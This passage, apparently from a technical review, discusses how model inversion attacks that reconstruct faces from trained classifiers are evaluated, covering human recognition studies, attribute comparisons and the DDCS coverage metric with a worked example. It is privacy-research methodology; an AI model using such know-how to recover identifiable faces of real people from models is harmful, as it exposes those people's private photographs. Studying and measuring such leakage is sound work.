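The result is useful because people don't make the same mistakes as ArcFace when comparing faces. When forced to choose, participants usually thought Prediction-to-Image's faces looked more like the target than RLB-MI's did. This doesn't show that either face was recognisable, because participants had to pick one even if neither resembled the target. Picture quality may also have influenced the choice, since StyleGAN produces sharper faces than the conventional GAN behind RLB-MI. The study used CelebA for both the private and the public photographs, which is the easier of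 the two settings for Prediction-to-Image.

A matching test comes closer to measuring whether people recognise the person. In Shen and colleagues' survey, 156 people saw a face reconstructed by LBFTI and tried to pick the original from four real photographs. They were right 91.79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But the three wrong photographs were chosen at random, so people could often find the original by sex, age or skin colour. The test would be much more informative if the wrong photographs showed similar-looking people.

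Asking people whether a reconstruction shows the target, yes or no, is an even stricter test. In *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (2025), human annotators judged whether each reconstruction showed the same identity as the private images, and they accepted between 53.42% and 61.21%. That study attacked models that process both images and text, and one of its three datasets contained dogs, so the figures are weak evidence about face encoders. An evaluation of Prediction-to-Image should ask the same question, preferably with real photographs of the target and of look-alikes mixed in to measure how often people accept each.

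### Attributes as evidence of likeness

Prediction-to-Image also scored highest in Liu and colleagues' test of facial attributes. PLG-MI, the white-box attack that had beaten it on identity, scored lowest at 69.5%. This fits the idea that high attack accuracy can overstate how much a reconstruction looks like the target, but the test has two problems.

The attribute test covers only the reconstructions that the evaluation classifier classifies as successful, so each method's score comes from a different set of faces. If some of these are false positives, the test includes them too.

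Pooling the attributes of all a person's photographs also means that someone who wears heavy makeup in one picture counts as wearing it, but a single reconstruction can't show everything a person has worn. This may explain why no attack scored above 43.5% for big lips, although always giving the more common answer to a yes-or-no question would score at least 50%. Comparing a reconstruction's attributes with those of one particular photograph would avoid the problem, but that requires an instance-specific attack.

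### How close reconstructions come to training images

A recognisable portrait may still be far from any photograph in the training set. *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Diversity and Distance Composite Score (DDCS), which measures, image by image, how much of the training set an attack recovers.

For each reconstruction, the tester finds the nearest training image by LPIPS and records the distance. Each training image $i$ thus collects a set of distances, $S_i$, which may be empty. The best-case version of the score is

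$$\mathrm{DDCS}_{best} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,S_i \neq \emptyset} \frac{1}{\min(S_i) + c}$$

where $N$ is the number of training images and $c$ is a constant that limits the effect of very small distances. Another version uses the average distance instead of the minimum. Suppose there are four training images and $c = 1$. Two reconstructions lie nearest to the first image, at distances of 0.2 and 0.4, and one lies nearest to the second, at 0.25. The score is $(1/1.2 + 1/1.25)/4 \approx 0.41$. The two unmatched images add nothing, and neither does the weaker copy of the first.

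Li, Bai and colleagues tested DDCS on artificial attacks that used real training images as the reconstructions. Accuracy was close to 100% even with only a few images per person, whereas DDCS rose as they added more. When they used the whole training set and duplicated some images, FID got worse, although no images were missing, and DDCS stayed about the same. Nearest-neighbour distance, an older measure, averages over the reconstructions, so an attack can do well on it by repeating one good image.

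In real attacks on a VGG16 classifier of 1,000 people from the UMDFaces collection, PPA scored 97.67% accuracy but only 0.32 coverage, meaning that most training images had no match. When Li, Bai and colleagues adapted the generator to produce more varied faces, accuracy stayed at 97.67%, while coverage rose to 0.39 and best-case DDCS rose from 0.52 to 0.71.

A match with a training image doesn't by itself show that a reconstruction depicts the right person. Every reconstruction has a nearest training image, however distant, and because LPIPS measures general visual similarity, that image may show someone else. The test also doesn't compare the reconstructions with photographs that the classifier never saw. If they were just as similar to unseen photographs of the same people, the attack would have recovered those people's appearance but not their particular training images.

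For an instance-specific encoder, the tester knows which photograph each reconstruction came from and can compare them directly. DDCS does not use that pairing. The encoder in the earlier example always swaps a smile for a serious face, so every reconstruction would exactly match the person's other photograph and the DDCS score would be perfect.
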